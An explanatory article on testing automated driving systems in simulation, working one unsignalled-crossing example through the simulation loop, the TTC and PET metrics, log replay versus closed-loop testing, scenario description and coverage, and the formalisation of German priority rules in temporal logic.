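# Testing automated vehicles in simulation: scenarios, formal methods and interaction with other road users

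## How a driving system is tested in simulation

An automated vehicle can drive without a person steering, braking or watching the road, at least in some places and conditions. Its developer has to find out whether it drives safely before it carries passengers, and again whenever its software changes. Much of this testing now takes place in simulation. A computer reproduces a road and its traffic, the driving software operates a virtual car there, and engineers examine what happens.

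SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task covers what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching for hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination. Adaptive cruise control is therefore not an ADS, because it only keeps a distance to the car ahead. Automatic emergency braking is not one either, because it acts only for a moment. An ADS is Level 3 or above on the standard's scale from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

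The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The limits of an ODD are not always sharp. In another SAE example, a highway system requires visible lane lines, but it may carry on through a short stretch of faded paint by using its map and the car ahead, and ask the human to take over only when the lines stay missing. Testers use the ODD to decide what to simulate, and simulating only fresh paint would leave out a condition this highway system has to handle.

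Developers use simulation because dangerous encounters are too rare on real roads to wait for and too risky to stage, and because measuring a fleet's crash rate on roads would take an impractical amount of driving. *Building the driver of the future* (Haq, 2026) puts General Motors' simulation at roughly 100 years of human driving every day. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, reports "billions of miles" in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million driverless miles on roads. These are the companies' own totals, and readers cannot tell from them how many of the miles were difficult or lifelike. Haq, who runs vehicle autonomy at General Motors, acknowledges that even the most advanced simulation cannot perfectly replicate real driving.

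### One step of the loop

Two cars approach an X-shaped crossing on different roads. The crossing has no traffic lights or priority signs. An ADS drives the car under test, which engineers call the ego vehicle. The other car is a simulated road user, a term that also covers cyclists and pedestrians. Both cars are 4 m long and 2 m wide and travel at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Their paths cross in a 2 m by 2 m square called the conflict zone. The front of the ego vehicle is 30 m from this zone and the front of the other car is 32 m from it, so they will collide if neither changes speed or direction.

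According to Haq, an ADS has to perceive its surroundings, predict how they will change, plan a path and control the vehicle. At the crossing, perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into an object with a position and a speed, such as a car 32 m from the conflict zone moving at 10 m/s. Prediction estimates where that car will be over the next few seconds. Planning determines whether the ADS goes first or gives way, and control converts that decision into steering and pedal commands. Some developers build these parts as separate programs, while others train a single "end-to-end" neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path.

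The simulator advances in short steps. *RECAST* (2026), which tests a planner on simulated camera images, divides 16 seconds of driving into 32 planning cycles, one every half second. At the crossing, a cycle begins when the simulator produces the scene and passes it to the ADS. Suppose the ADS decides to give way and requests braking at 2.5 m/s². A vehicle model then calculates how the car moves. Half a second later, the ego vehicle is 4.7 m further on and has slowed to 8.75 m/s. Vehicle models differ greatly in detail. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, describes one that needs only a speed and a steering angle, and another that tracks 36 quantities and treats each tyre separately.

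The other car moves during the same half second. If a driver model controls it, that model takes the same scene as input and outputs its own action, such as holding the car's speed. The model can respond to the ego vehicle's braking only in the next cycle, when the new positions appear in the scene. The loop repeats until both cars have crossed, they collide, or the simulation reaches its time limit.

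Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the step as s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)). The state of the scene is s, which at the crossing means the positions and speeds of the two cars. The "disturbance" x is whatever the tester can vary, such as the other driver's braking or an error in a sensor reading. The function f contains everything else, including the ADS. In this model, the same starting state and disturbances always give the same run, so an engineer who finds a crash can reproduce it, change the software and rerun the same scenario.

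### Measuring how close the cars came

Most runs end without a collision, so engineers want to know how close each run came to one. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the conflict zone and the other entering it.

Suppose this time that the ego vehicle holds 10 m/s at the crossing and the other driver gives way. The front of the ego vehicle reaches the conflict zone after 30/10 = 3.0 seconds. Its rear leaves the zone after another 6 m (2 m for the zone plus 4 m for the car), at 3.6 seconds. If the other car kept its initial speed, it would arrive at 32/10 = 3.2 seconds, while the ego vehicle is still in the zone, so TTC at the start is 3.2 seconds.

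The other driver now brakes at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, which slows the car to 5 m/s over 15 m. The car covers the remaining 17 m in 3.4 seconds and enters the conflict zone at 5.4 seconds.

PET = 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8 seconds

After half a second of braking, the other car is 27.3 m from the zone and travelling at 8.75 m/s. If it kept that speed, it would arrive at 3.62 seconds, only two hundredths of a second after the ego vehicle has left. Because TTC is calculated assuming constant speed, there is no longer a predicted collision, and TTC jumps from about 3.1 seconds to infinity. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* rates TTC as much less valid at intersections than for one car following another. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalised intersections, explains that people there turn, yield and brake all the time, which breaks the assumption of steady motion.

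PET has no such jump, but it can be calculated only after the event, and only if the two road users' paths actually cross. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) used both measures because TTC could still register an encounter in which the pedestrian stopped short of the vehicle's path. Neither measure accounts for how severe the crash would have been, so an encounter at walking pace and one at motorway speed can both have a PET of 1.8 seconds.

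### Open-loop tests, log replay and closed-loop simulation

Much of the traffic in simulators comes from recordings of real roads. Suppose the encounter just described was recorded on a real road, with a human driving the car that crossed first. An engineer who wants to know how an ADS would have handled it can use the recording in several ways.

| Test | What moves the ego vehicle | What moves the other road users |
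|---|---|---|
| Open-loop test | The recording | The recording |
| Log replay | The ADS | The recording |
| Closed-loop simulation | The ADS | Models that respond to the ego vehicle |

Log replay is also called "closed-loop non-reactive" in the planning benchmark nuPlan, according to *Sequence of Expert* (2025). It is "closed-loop" because the ego vehicle's own position depends on what the ADS does.

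In an open-loop test, the ADS receives the recorded scene and outputs the path it would take, and a program measures how far that path lies from the human driver's. An ADS that planned to brake at the crossing, as in the half-second step above, would be 5 m short of the human's position after two seconds and would score an error of 5 m, whether the braking was sensible caution or a mistake. The test also cannot show what the braking would have led to, because the ego vehicle follows the recording regardless. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, tested two end-to-end planners in both open and closed loop. In closed-loop simulation their overall driving scores differed by only 0.02, too little to rank them, but the runs exposed a trade-off between progress along the route and safety. The open-loop test could not have shown that trade-off, since the recording fixes the progress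 in advance. *CriticalScenes* (2026) similarly interprets earlier closed-loop benchmarks as showing that a planner with strong open-loop scores may still drive badly when its own actions affect what happens next.

In log replay the ADS drives, but the simulation becomes unrealistic as soon as the ADS does something the human driver did not. If the cautious ADS drives the first car, it brakes for two seconds down to 5 m/s, reaches the conflict zone at 5.0 seconds and would leave it at 6.2 seconds. The other car repeats its recorded motion, so it also slows to 5 m/s, enters the zone at 5.4 seconds and hits the side of the first car, which the simulator logs as a collision. On a real road, the other driver would have seen the first car slow down and either gone ahead of it or braked harder.

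The opposite error, passing a faulty ADS, is worse for safety. An ADS with a perception fault might never detect the other car and hold 10 m/s. It still passes in log replay, with a PET of 1.8 seconds, because the recorded driver gives way every time.

Researchers who know all this still use log replay, partly because the recorded movements are those of real people, whereas models that respond can be unstable or unrealistic, as *DriveE2E* (2025) notes in defending its own use of recordings. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model among road users that respond but tests it with log replay, because it would otherwise be hard to tell whether a poor result was the fault of the ego vehicle or of the model that moves everyone else. That argument is fair for comparing two planners on an open highway, where other drivers would have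 done much the same anyway, but weak at the crossing, where the outcome depends on how each driver responds to the other.

Closed-loop simulation needs driver models instead of a fixed script, and its results are only as good as those models. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) that popular simulators typically rely on simple rules or on replay. Newer benchmarks such as *nuPlan-R* (2025) use models trained on traffic data instead.

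### Simulating objects or simulating sensor data

A simulator can present the scene to the ADS at two levels. In object-level simulation, the ADS receives a list of objects, such as cars, with the length, position and speed of each. In sensor simulation, it receives the data its sensors would have produced, such as camera images and distance measurements from lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser pulses. Its perception software then has to detect the objects in that data.

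Object-level simulation needs far less computing time. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes a General Motors simulator with an abstract mode called Boxworld, which keeps positions, speeds and traffic rules but omits puddles and potholes. Boxworld simulates 1,000 km of driving per second of computing time on a graphics processor. General Motors uses it to train driving decisions, such as when to merge or how to get through an intersection, and uses photorealistic images to train perception. In testing, too, an object-level run of the crossing can show that the ADS misjudges a gap, but not that it overlooks a dark car at dusk, because the object list it receives already contains the car.

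Sensor simulation covers that case but has a difficulty similar to log replay's. A recorded image shows the road from where the camera was, so once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, the simulator has to invent the view. Waymo wants to simulate such departures, for instance to learn whether its car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. It reports that methods which purely reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the new route strays too far, and it uses a generative model to produce the missing camera and lidar data. Invented views can mislead the software under test. *RECAST* ran one planner through the same scenes several times, changing only the method used to render the other vehicles, and the results changed, so a crash in such a run may be caused by the renderer. Developers also combine levels of simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*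 (2025) describes combining a compact description of the scene with simulated sensor data to keep large numbers of runs practical.

### Three questions for a test

Whatever the simulator, engineers may want to know three different things about the crossing: whether they can rule out a collision, whether they can find one, and how often collisions would happen.

Ruling out a collision requires a proof that no behaviour open to the other driver, within stated limits on speed and acceleration, ever puts both cars in the conflict zone at once. The proof uses a mathematical model of the system and must cover every possibility. Corso and colleagues note that such methods are often hard to apply to large problems. They generally cannot handle neural networks with millions of parameters.

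A search program varies the disturbances, here the other car's speed and braking, until a run ends in a crash. It can work without information about the inside of the ADS, and one crash is enough to show a fault. If the search finds no crash, more runs increase confidence but cannot prove that none is possible. A search that does find a crash can also mislead. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) observes that these methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

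Estimating how often the system will crash also requires a model of how likely each disturbance is. The failure probability is the share of encounters that end in a crash when the other driver behaves according to that model. A search might find a collision that happens only if the other driver accelerates hard at the last moment, and the estimate depends on whether drivers do that once in a hundred crossings or once in ten million. If the modelled drivers give way more readily than real drivers do, the estimated crash rate will be too low, however many simulations are run.

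## Scenarios and how much of the road they cover

An ADS that handles one encounter at a crossing may fail in the next, where the other car comes a little faster or from behind a hedge. Developers therefore describe the situations their vehicle may meet, which they call scenarios, run a selection of them and argue that the selection represents the rest.

### What counts as a scenario

ISO 34501, a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, usually including the ADS and its interactions while it performs the driving task. A scene is a snapshot, such as the positions and speeds of both cars at the crossing at one instant, together with the road and the weather. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a safety standard about hazards caused by shortcomings in a system's specification or performance, uses a wider definition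 that also includes goals and values, so the other driver's wish to cross first would be part of the scenario. ISO warns readers of ISO 34501 that its terms may differ from those in other standards.

An operational design domain (ODD) lists conditions but no events. "Unsignalled crossings in daylight" could be part of an ODD, while what two cars do at such a crossing is a scenario. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria. At the crossing, the ego vehicle might have to keep a post-encroachment time (PET) of at least 1.5 seconds and get across within 20 seconds. Without the 20-second limit, a vehicle that stopped and never moved again would pass. ISO (2025) also requires a test case to have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result.

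### From a sentence to a run

The practice of describing scenarios at several levels of detail grew out of PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels because the users of scenarios have incompatible needs. Experts discuss hazards in sentences, engineers write technical requirements as ranges of values, and a simulator takes a file of numbers, which must be single values for a test to be repeatable. Other researchers added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, in 2021.

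A functional scenario describes the crossing in ordinary language: two cars approach on different roads, and the other driver slows down. An abstract scenario states this as formal constraints that a program can check, such as "both cars start outside the conflict zone" and "the other car is slower when it enters the zone than at the start". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, so the other car might start 20 to 50 m from the zone, travel at 5 to 15 m/s and brake at 0 to 4 m/s². A concrete scenario fixes every value. If the other car starts 32 m from the zone at 10 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, the result is the encounter that ended with a PET of 1.8 seconds when the ego vehicle held its speed.

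Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that a "concrete" scenario has meant either the values fixed before a run or the complete motion the run produces. In closed-loop simulation, the same starting values produce a different motion for each version of the ADS. Two teams therefore need to share the driver models as well as the starting values, or they may not be testing the same encounter.

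Menzel and colleagues also allowed a logical scenario to link its parameters, for example by making lane width vary with curve radius. Neurohr and colleagues report that practitioners did not adopt such links and that the standard file format left them out. Without these links, a program that draws each value separately will produce combinations that real roads seldom contain.

### What goes into a scenario

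The six-layer model gives engineers a common list of what to describe, because two engineers describing the same crossing may otherwise leave out different things. PEGASUS used the model for motorways. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to towns, where buildings and trees matter much more.

| Layer | Contents | Example at the crossing |
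|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic lights | Two roads without priority signs |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, street lamps | A hedge that hides the other car |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | Cones that narrow one approach |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | The two cars and their movements |
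| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, road wetness | Dusk and a wet surface |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages, states of traffic lights | A message that the other car will turn left |

An object's layer can change. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, to layer 4 while it falls and to layer 3 once it lies on the road. Engineers can also leave out layers, such as those that describe the hedge and the dusk when they test only planning.

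Scholtes and colleagues restrict the layered model to what is physically observable, which excludes goals and expected behaviour. No layer therefore includes the other driver's intention to go first, although it may decide the outcome of the encounter. The tester has to put that intention into the driver model.

### Where scenarios come from

Experts derive some scenarios by reasoning about hazards. They take a driving situation, add a malfunction and ask what could happen. Menzel and colleagues mention a German project in which researchers analysed every combination of scenario elements for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders. This was possible because the vehicle had a very limited task.

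Crash records provide test scenarios based on situations that have already hurt people. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) took eighteen kinds of vehicle-to-vehicle encounter from the catalogue of pre-crash situations by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Trajectories fixed in advance could effectively express only four of them. As in log replay, a car on a fixed trajectory cannot time a cut-in to the ego vehicle's movements. The paper's driver model, which plans its movements during the run, reproduced all eighteen apart from one variant.

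Crashes are rare and their records are incomplete. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, therefore used accident databases and police records to choose recording sites, where they looked for near misses, which are more common. Every source they used has gaps. Accident reconstructions cover the last 30 seconds before a crash but lack accurate trajectories. A lidar on a roadside pole can record for weeks but does not capture vehicle lights, such as indicators. An aircraft covers a longer stretch of road but cannot record at night or in fog.

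Ordinary traffic recordings are the largest source of scenarios. The highD dataset contains more than 40,000 km of driving, filmed by drones above six sites on German motorways. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) treated each suitable vehicle in the dataset as the ego vehicle once and extracted over 200,000 scenarios automatically. Most were uneventful. In about 102,000 of them the ego vehicle followed a car at steady speed, while in about 3,000 another car cut in.

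### Giving instructions or stating constraints

In an imperative scenario language, the writer specifies what each road user does and when. For the crossing, the writer would give the other car a starting position, a speed and a time to brake. OpenSCENARIO XML, a format from the industry standards body ASAM, works this way. In a declarative language, the writer states conditions that a run must meet, and a program finds movements that meet them. ASAM's OpenSCENARIO DSL, which appeared in 2022, is mainly declarative. The distinction is not sharp. Neurohr and colleagues class the probabilistic language Scenic as declarative, while Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, call it operational.

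A declarative description can be much shorter than a logical scenario. Suppose the other driver may either brake or hold speed in each of ten half-second steps, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible behaviours. The single constraint "brake or hold at every step" covers them all and stays the same length for twenty steps, whereas a logical scenario needs a separate yes/no parameter for each step. Neurohr and colleagues prove a general version of this point, though they expect the two approaches to be equally expressive in practice.

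A program can draw thousands of sets of values from a logical scenario in seconds. Generating a run from a declarative description is harder because the program must find movements that satisfy a list of constraints, and for some logics no algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists. Declarative descriptions are better suited to checking whether a finished run is an example of the scenario.

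RoadLogic, which Bartocci and colleagues published in March 2026, is by their account the first open-source program to turn OpenSCENARIO DSL descriptions into simulation runs. It converts the description into a chain of stages, with a condition for moving from each stage to the next. For example, an overtaking car must start behind another in the same lane, then be in the lane to its left, then be ahead of it, and finally be ahead in the same lane. A logic solver searches for a plan that meets these conditions in order, on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. Extra rules forbid collisions and immediate repeated lane changes. A motion planner then converts the plan into movements that a real vehicle could make, and a monitor rejects any run that no longer matches the description.

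Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven scenario descriptions: car following, four versions of overtaking, a lane change and a parked obstacle. It made ten runs of each, and all 70 matched their descriptions, mostly after a few minutes of computing. But the runs for each description were very similar, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the old one. Sampling the starting parameters gave much more variety over 50 attempts per description, but some of these runs didn't match their descriptions and others timed out, especially when the car being overtaken had to keep its lane.

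One run satisfied the description of overtaking without being the intended manoeuvre. The car in front moved into the left lane and ended up behind the other car there. The description did not prohibit this, so the researchers had to add a requirement that the car in front stay in its lane.

These tests show that RoadLogic can produce the traffic someone describes. Because the same motion planner drove all the cars, they don't show how often a run would still match the description with an independent ADS driving. RoadLogic also cannot yet generate the crossing, because Bartocci and colleagues leave roads other than highways to future research.

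### Measuring coverage

Even a catalogue of a million scenarios may include none on a wet road. Coverage metrics measure how much of an ODD, or of a body of recordings, a set of scenarios captures. In the tag-based metric of de Gelder and colleagues, the analyst sorts scenarios into categories, tags them and counts the number of scenarios, N, for each pair of tag and category. Counts above a chosen target, n, do not increase the coverage score.

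Coverage(n) = sum of min(n, N) over all pairs ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Suppose the crossing has two categories, "ego vehicle first" and "other car first", and two tags, "dry" and "wet". The four pairs of category and tag contain 40, 25, 12 and 3 scenarios, and the target is 10 per pair. Scenarios above the target do not count, so coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 3)/40 = 82.5%.

With ten categories and 18 tags, the highD scenarios reached 100% coverage when the target was 10 examples per pair. They fell short when the target was 100, because the rarest pair had only 12 examples.

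The same researchers found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining quarter, no vehicle was doing anything on their list. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100% without any new data. So would replacing the list with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", although these categories don't describe what the vehicles did. False detections also raise coverage. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of tags and categories used to calculate it.

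De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which concerns whether details are missing. A recording of the crossing without the other car's trajectory could still count towards coverage. They add that an ADS has to cope with the conditions it actually meets, which may differ from the ODD its developer specified.

### Why nobody runs them all

The crossing easily has ten parameters: the starting distance and speed of each car, when the other driver brakes and how hard, the length of the other car, the grip of the road, the light and the position of the hedge. With ten values for each, there are ten billion concrete scenarios. If each lasts ten seconds, a thousand simulators running in real time would need about three years to run them all. An eleventh parameter with ten values would raise that to about 32 years.

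At 50,000 times real time, the speed General Motors gives for its object-level training simulator, a single machine would finish the ten billion scenarios in 23 days, if the ADS could also run that fast. Adding four more parameters would extend this to more than 600 years. Testers therefore sample the scenarios or search them for failures, and have to justify what they conclude about the ones they did not run.

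### Whether passing a catalogue shows safety

Passing every scenario in a developer's catalogue shows that an ADS is safe throughout its ODD only if the catalogue contains every kind of situation, the scenario parameters include everything that affects the outcome, and the ADS behaves much the same between the tested values as it does at them.

Researchers can estimate completeness from data, but they can't check it by listing every situation, because the variety within an ODD is in theory infinite. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a method by Hauer and colleagues that treats recording traffic like drawing balls from an urn, with a colour for each scenario category. The method calculates how many recordings are needed to see every category with a chosen certainty. If a category makes up one in 10,000 encounters,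 about 30,000 independent recordings give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This answers the complaint that completeness is unknowable, but the answer depends on how rare a category the analyst is willing to miss. The same 30,000 recordings have only a 3% chance of containing a one-in-a-million category, which a fleet making a million crossings a day would meet about once a day. The recordings must also come from the kind of traffic in which the vehicle will drive. Crossings are less well covered in this respect than motorways, where PEGASUS began and where the highD data come from. ISO (2022) likewise limits ISO 34502, its framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, to limited-access highways.

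The choice of parameters is harder to justify with data. In the logical scenario above, the other driver brakes once, at a constant rate. A real driver may slow down, hesitate and then accelerate, which no values in that scenario can reproduce. Adding this behaviour takes at least two more parameters, which multiplies the number of runs by a hundred.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead simplifies the scenarios. It reduces most situations to at most three lanes and the six nearest road users, and treats a pedestrian crossing the road as a vehicle changing lanes. A scenario ends when the set of nearest road users changes. This keeps the number of parameters manageable, but someone still has to show that the omitted details do not matter. That seems doubtful at a crossing, where a driver may respond to a car's exact position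 or to a slight hesitation.

An ADS's behaviour can easily change abruptly between tested points when it has to choose between going and waiting. Suppose the other car travels at a constant 10 m/s, and the developer tests starting distances of 35 m and 40 m. At 35 m, the ADS gives way. At 40 m, it goes first and clears the conflict zone at 3.6 seconds, 0.4 seconds before the other car arrives. At 38 m, which the developer didn't test, the ADS brakes at 2.5 m/s² for half a second, then switches to going first and continues at 8.75 m/s. The other car enters the zone at 3.8 seconds, but the ADS doesn't leave until 4.1 seconds, so they collide. The ADS would have avoided the crash if it had kept to either decision.

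In a simpler setting, Zhou and colleagues prove that every scenario on the straight line between two safe ones is also safe. They consider a car that follows another in a single lane and whose acceleration is a fixed linear function of the two speeds and the gap. Keeping the time to collision (TTC) above a threshold at each time step is then a linear inequality. The scenarios that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex set, which by definition contains the straight line between any two of its points.

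The crossing lacks this property even when the ADS makes no decisions. When both cars hold 10 m/s and the ego vehicle starts at 30 m, the other car crosses first if it starts at 20 m and second if it starts at 40 m, with 0.4 seconds to spare in both cases. If it starts halfway between, at 30 m, the cars arrive together and crash.

Random sampling doesn't require smoothness, because it estimates the dangerous share of the whole space. If a million random scenarios produce no failure, the failing share is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. That bound still allows up to 30,000 failures among the ten billion scenarios above, and it doesn't cover parameters outside the space.

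The volume-based method of Zhou and colleagues uses this share as a safety score and needs no data on how often each scenario occurs. In their car-following tests, calculating the score exactly took 36 minutes for one second of driving and exceeded the one-hour limit for two seconds. Random sampling handled five seconds of driving in under a minute, and its results were within about 1% of the exact ones where both were available. They then ranked six production cars using linear models fitted to recordings of their adaptive cruise control. The car with the best score had the shortest preferred time gap, about 0.5 seconds, but reacted most strongly to differences in speed. Since TTC divides by that difference, the choice of measure may partly explain why the car ranked first.

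The score also depends on the ranges. When both cars hold 10 m/s at the crossing, they collide if the other car starts between 24 and 36 m away. That is 40% of a range from 20 to 50 m, but only 10% of a range from 20 to 140 m. Comparing two vehicles over the same range removes much of this problem, and Zhou and colleagues argue that for very safe vehicles the ranking will approximately match a ranking by crash rate. Their argument depends on the scenarios in which only one of the two vehicles fails being about equally likely. One vehicle might fail when the other driver brakes slightly late, and the second when the other driver accelerates into the crossing. If the two sets of scenarios have the same volume, the vehicles get the same score, even if drivers brake late a thousand times as often as they accelerate into the crossing.

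## Stating formally what counts as safe driving

At the end of each run, a program checks whether the ego vehicle passed, usually with no engineer watching. Someone must therefore write the pass criterion beforehand, precisely enough that any two programs applying it would give the same result for the same run.

"No collision" is too weak a criterion for safe driving. If the ego vehicle pulls out at the crossing and the other driver stops just centimetres short of it, the run passes. The criterion can also be unfair, because it fails an ego vehicle that was waiting properly when another car hit it from behind.

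A fixed threshold for post-encroachment time (PET) or time to collision (TTC) can pass an unsafe run or fail a safe one. Suppose a run must have a PET of at least 1.5 seconds. If the other driver makes an emergency stop and then waits for five seconds, PET is above five seconds and the ego vehicle passes. If both cars creep over the crossing at 2 m/s and the other car enters the conflict zone one second after the ego vehicle leaves it, the run fails. Yet the other car could have stopped within half a metre by braking at 4 m/s².

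TTC has a similar problem. A car following 5 m behind another, with both travelling at 15 m/s, has an infinite TTC because the gap is not closing. If the car in front brakes hard and the follower takes half a second to respond, the follower will travel 7.5 m before it starts to brake. A car closing on another that is just turning off the road has a short TTC but may be in little danger. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, criticise fixed rules of thumb, such as staying two seconds behind the car in front, for the same reason.

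### Requirements about time

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a run unfolds. Its operator G ("globally") means that something holds at every moment from now on, and F ("future") means that it holds at some moment from now on. "The distance always stays above 2.5 metres" and "after stopping, the car eventually proceeds" become:

G(distance > 2.5 m)

G(stopped → F(proceeding))

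The arrow means that if the condition on its left holds, the one on its right must hold too. No simulation can show a violation of the second formula, because a car still standing when the run ends might have moved off later. Testers therefore add a time limit, such as F[0,20], which means "at some moment within the next 20 seconds". Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that the older linear temporal logic cannot express durations, which limits the traffic rules it can cover. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic can express them.

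*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes that signal temporal logic also gives a number instead of a yes or no. This robustness value is the amount by which a run satisfies a requirement, or violates it if the value is negative. For "always", it is the smallest margin during the run, since a single violation fails the requirement, and for "eventually" it is the largest, since the condition only has to hold once.

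Once the ego vehicle has stopped at the crossing to let the other car pass, it must always stay more than 2.5 m from that car and exceed 1 m/s at some moment within three seconds.

| Time since stopping | Distance between the cars | Margin over 2.5 m | Speed of the ego vehicle | Margin over 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | 3.5 | 0 m/s | −1.0 |
| 1 s | 3.4 m | 0.9 | 0 m/s | −1.0 |
| 2 s | 2.9 m | 0.4 | 0.4 m/s | −0.6 |
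| 3 s | 5.2 m | 2.7 | 1.8 m/s | 0.8 |

The robustness value is 0.4 for the distance requirement and 0.8 for the requirement to proceed. If the limit were two seconds instead of three, the second value would be −0.6 and the run would fail. A run that must meet both requirements gets the smaller value, here 0.4. This compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the units unless the tester first rescales the margins. The value also does not depend on how long the margin stays small, so a car that spends ten seconds at 2.9 m gets the same 0.4. A robustness value is still far more useful than "passed", and search programs use it to move towards scenarios in which the vehicle fails.

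### Turning a priority law into a formula

Engineers who want a criterion with some authority can start from traffic law. Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), give priority at a crossing without signs to whoever comes from the right. The driver who has to wait may go on only if it is clear that doing so will not endanger or substantially hinder the other.

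Maierhofer and colleagues turned this "right before left" rule into metric temporal logic, using the regulations, court decisions, legal commentary and the advice of lawyers. In simplified form, their formula is:

G(ego vehicle comes from the left of the other car, with equal priority and no working traffic lights → (G(ego vehicle does not endanger the other car) or ego vehicle is not in the intersection))

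The hardest part to define is "does not endanger". While the ego vehicle is in the conflict zone, the other car must not be both within 15 m of it and braking at 1.0 m/s² or more, and it must not enter the zone within the next 1.0 second. If the other car is in the zone, the ego vehicle must not enter within the next 0.5 seconds. The last two conditions are again PET thresholds, but their values depend on which vehicle went first. Maierhofer and colleagues list all these numbers as user-defined parameters.

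In the earlier run, the ego vehicle crossed first with a PET of 1.8 seconds. If the other car came from the right, this run would satisfy the formula even though a driver with priority had to slow from 36 to 18 km/h. The PET is above the 1.0-second limit, and the other driver's braking, at 2.5 m/s², ended before the ego vehicle reached the conflict zone.

If the other driver had braked more gently, at a steady 1.5 m/s², the car would have reached the zone at about the same time, 5.3 seconds. But the run would have failed, because the car would still have been braking, less than 9 m away, while the ego vehicle crossed.

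The formula treats braking as a sign of danger and does not define "substantially hindered". An engineer could count any braking the ego vehicle causes, only braking above some rate, or the seconds the other driver loses, and each choice would fail different runs. One threshold cannot work for all of German traffic law, because the general duty is not to hinder others more than the circumstances make unavoidable, while a driver who overtakes must rule out any hindrance to oncoming traffic. Another provision lets a driver rely on someone else giving up priority only if the two have reached an understanding, and it is hard to see how a formula over positions and speeds could capture that. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), who also worked with lawyers, observed in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that traffic rules rarely have the level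 of detail an engineer would expect.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked drone recordings from two German intersections against their formulas. Almost all drivers obeyed the rules on priority signs and on giving way when turning left. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, which is low given that most of them never passed a stop sign. The formula requires a driver to stand still for three seconds within a metre before the line, but drivers rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just past it. A developer who adopted that formula would hold the ADS to a standard that many people don't meet. Both intersections had signs, so the recordings are a poor test of the right-before-left rule, and the researchers also built scenarios by hand to test it. Their rules leave out cyclists and pedestrians. They also assume a clear view, although German law lets a driver whose view is blocked edge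 forward until the road is visible.

Writing such formulas by hand is slow, and *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive set of them in 2020. Researchers now use language models for part of the work. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives the driving requirements that apply to a given traffic scenario, because legal duties vary with the situation and the jurisdiction. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts rules from ordinary language into Prolog, a logic programming language. This may well save labour, but translating a phrase such as "substantially hindered" still requires choosing a numerical threshold, and a court may later disagree with that choice.

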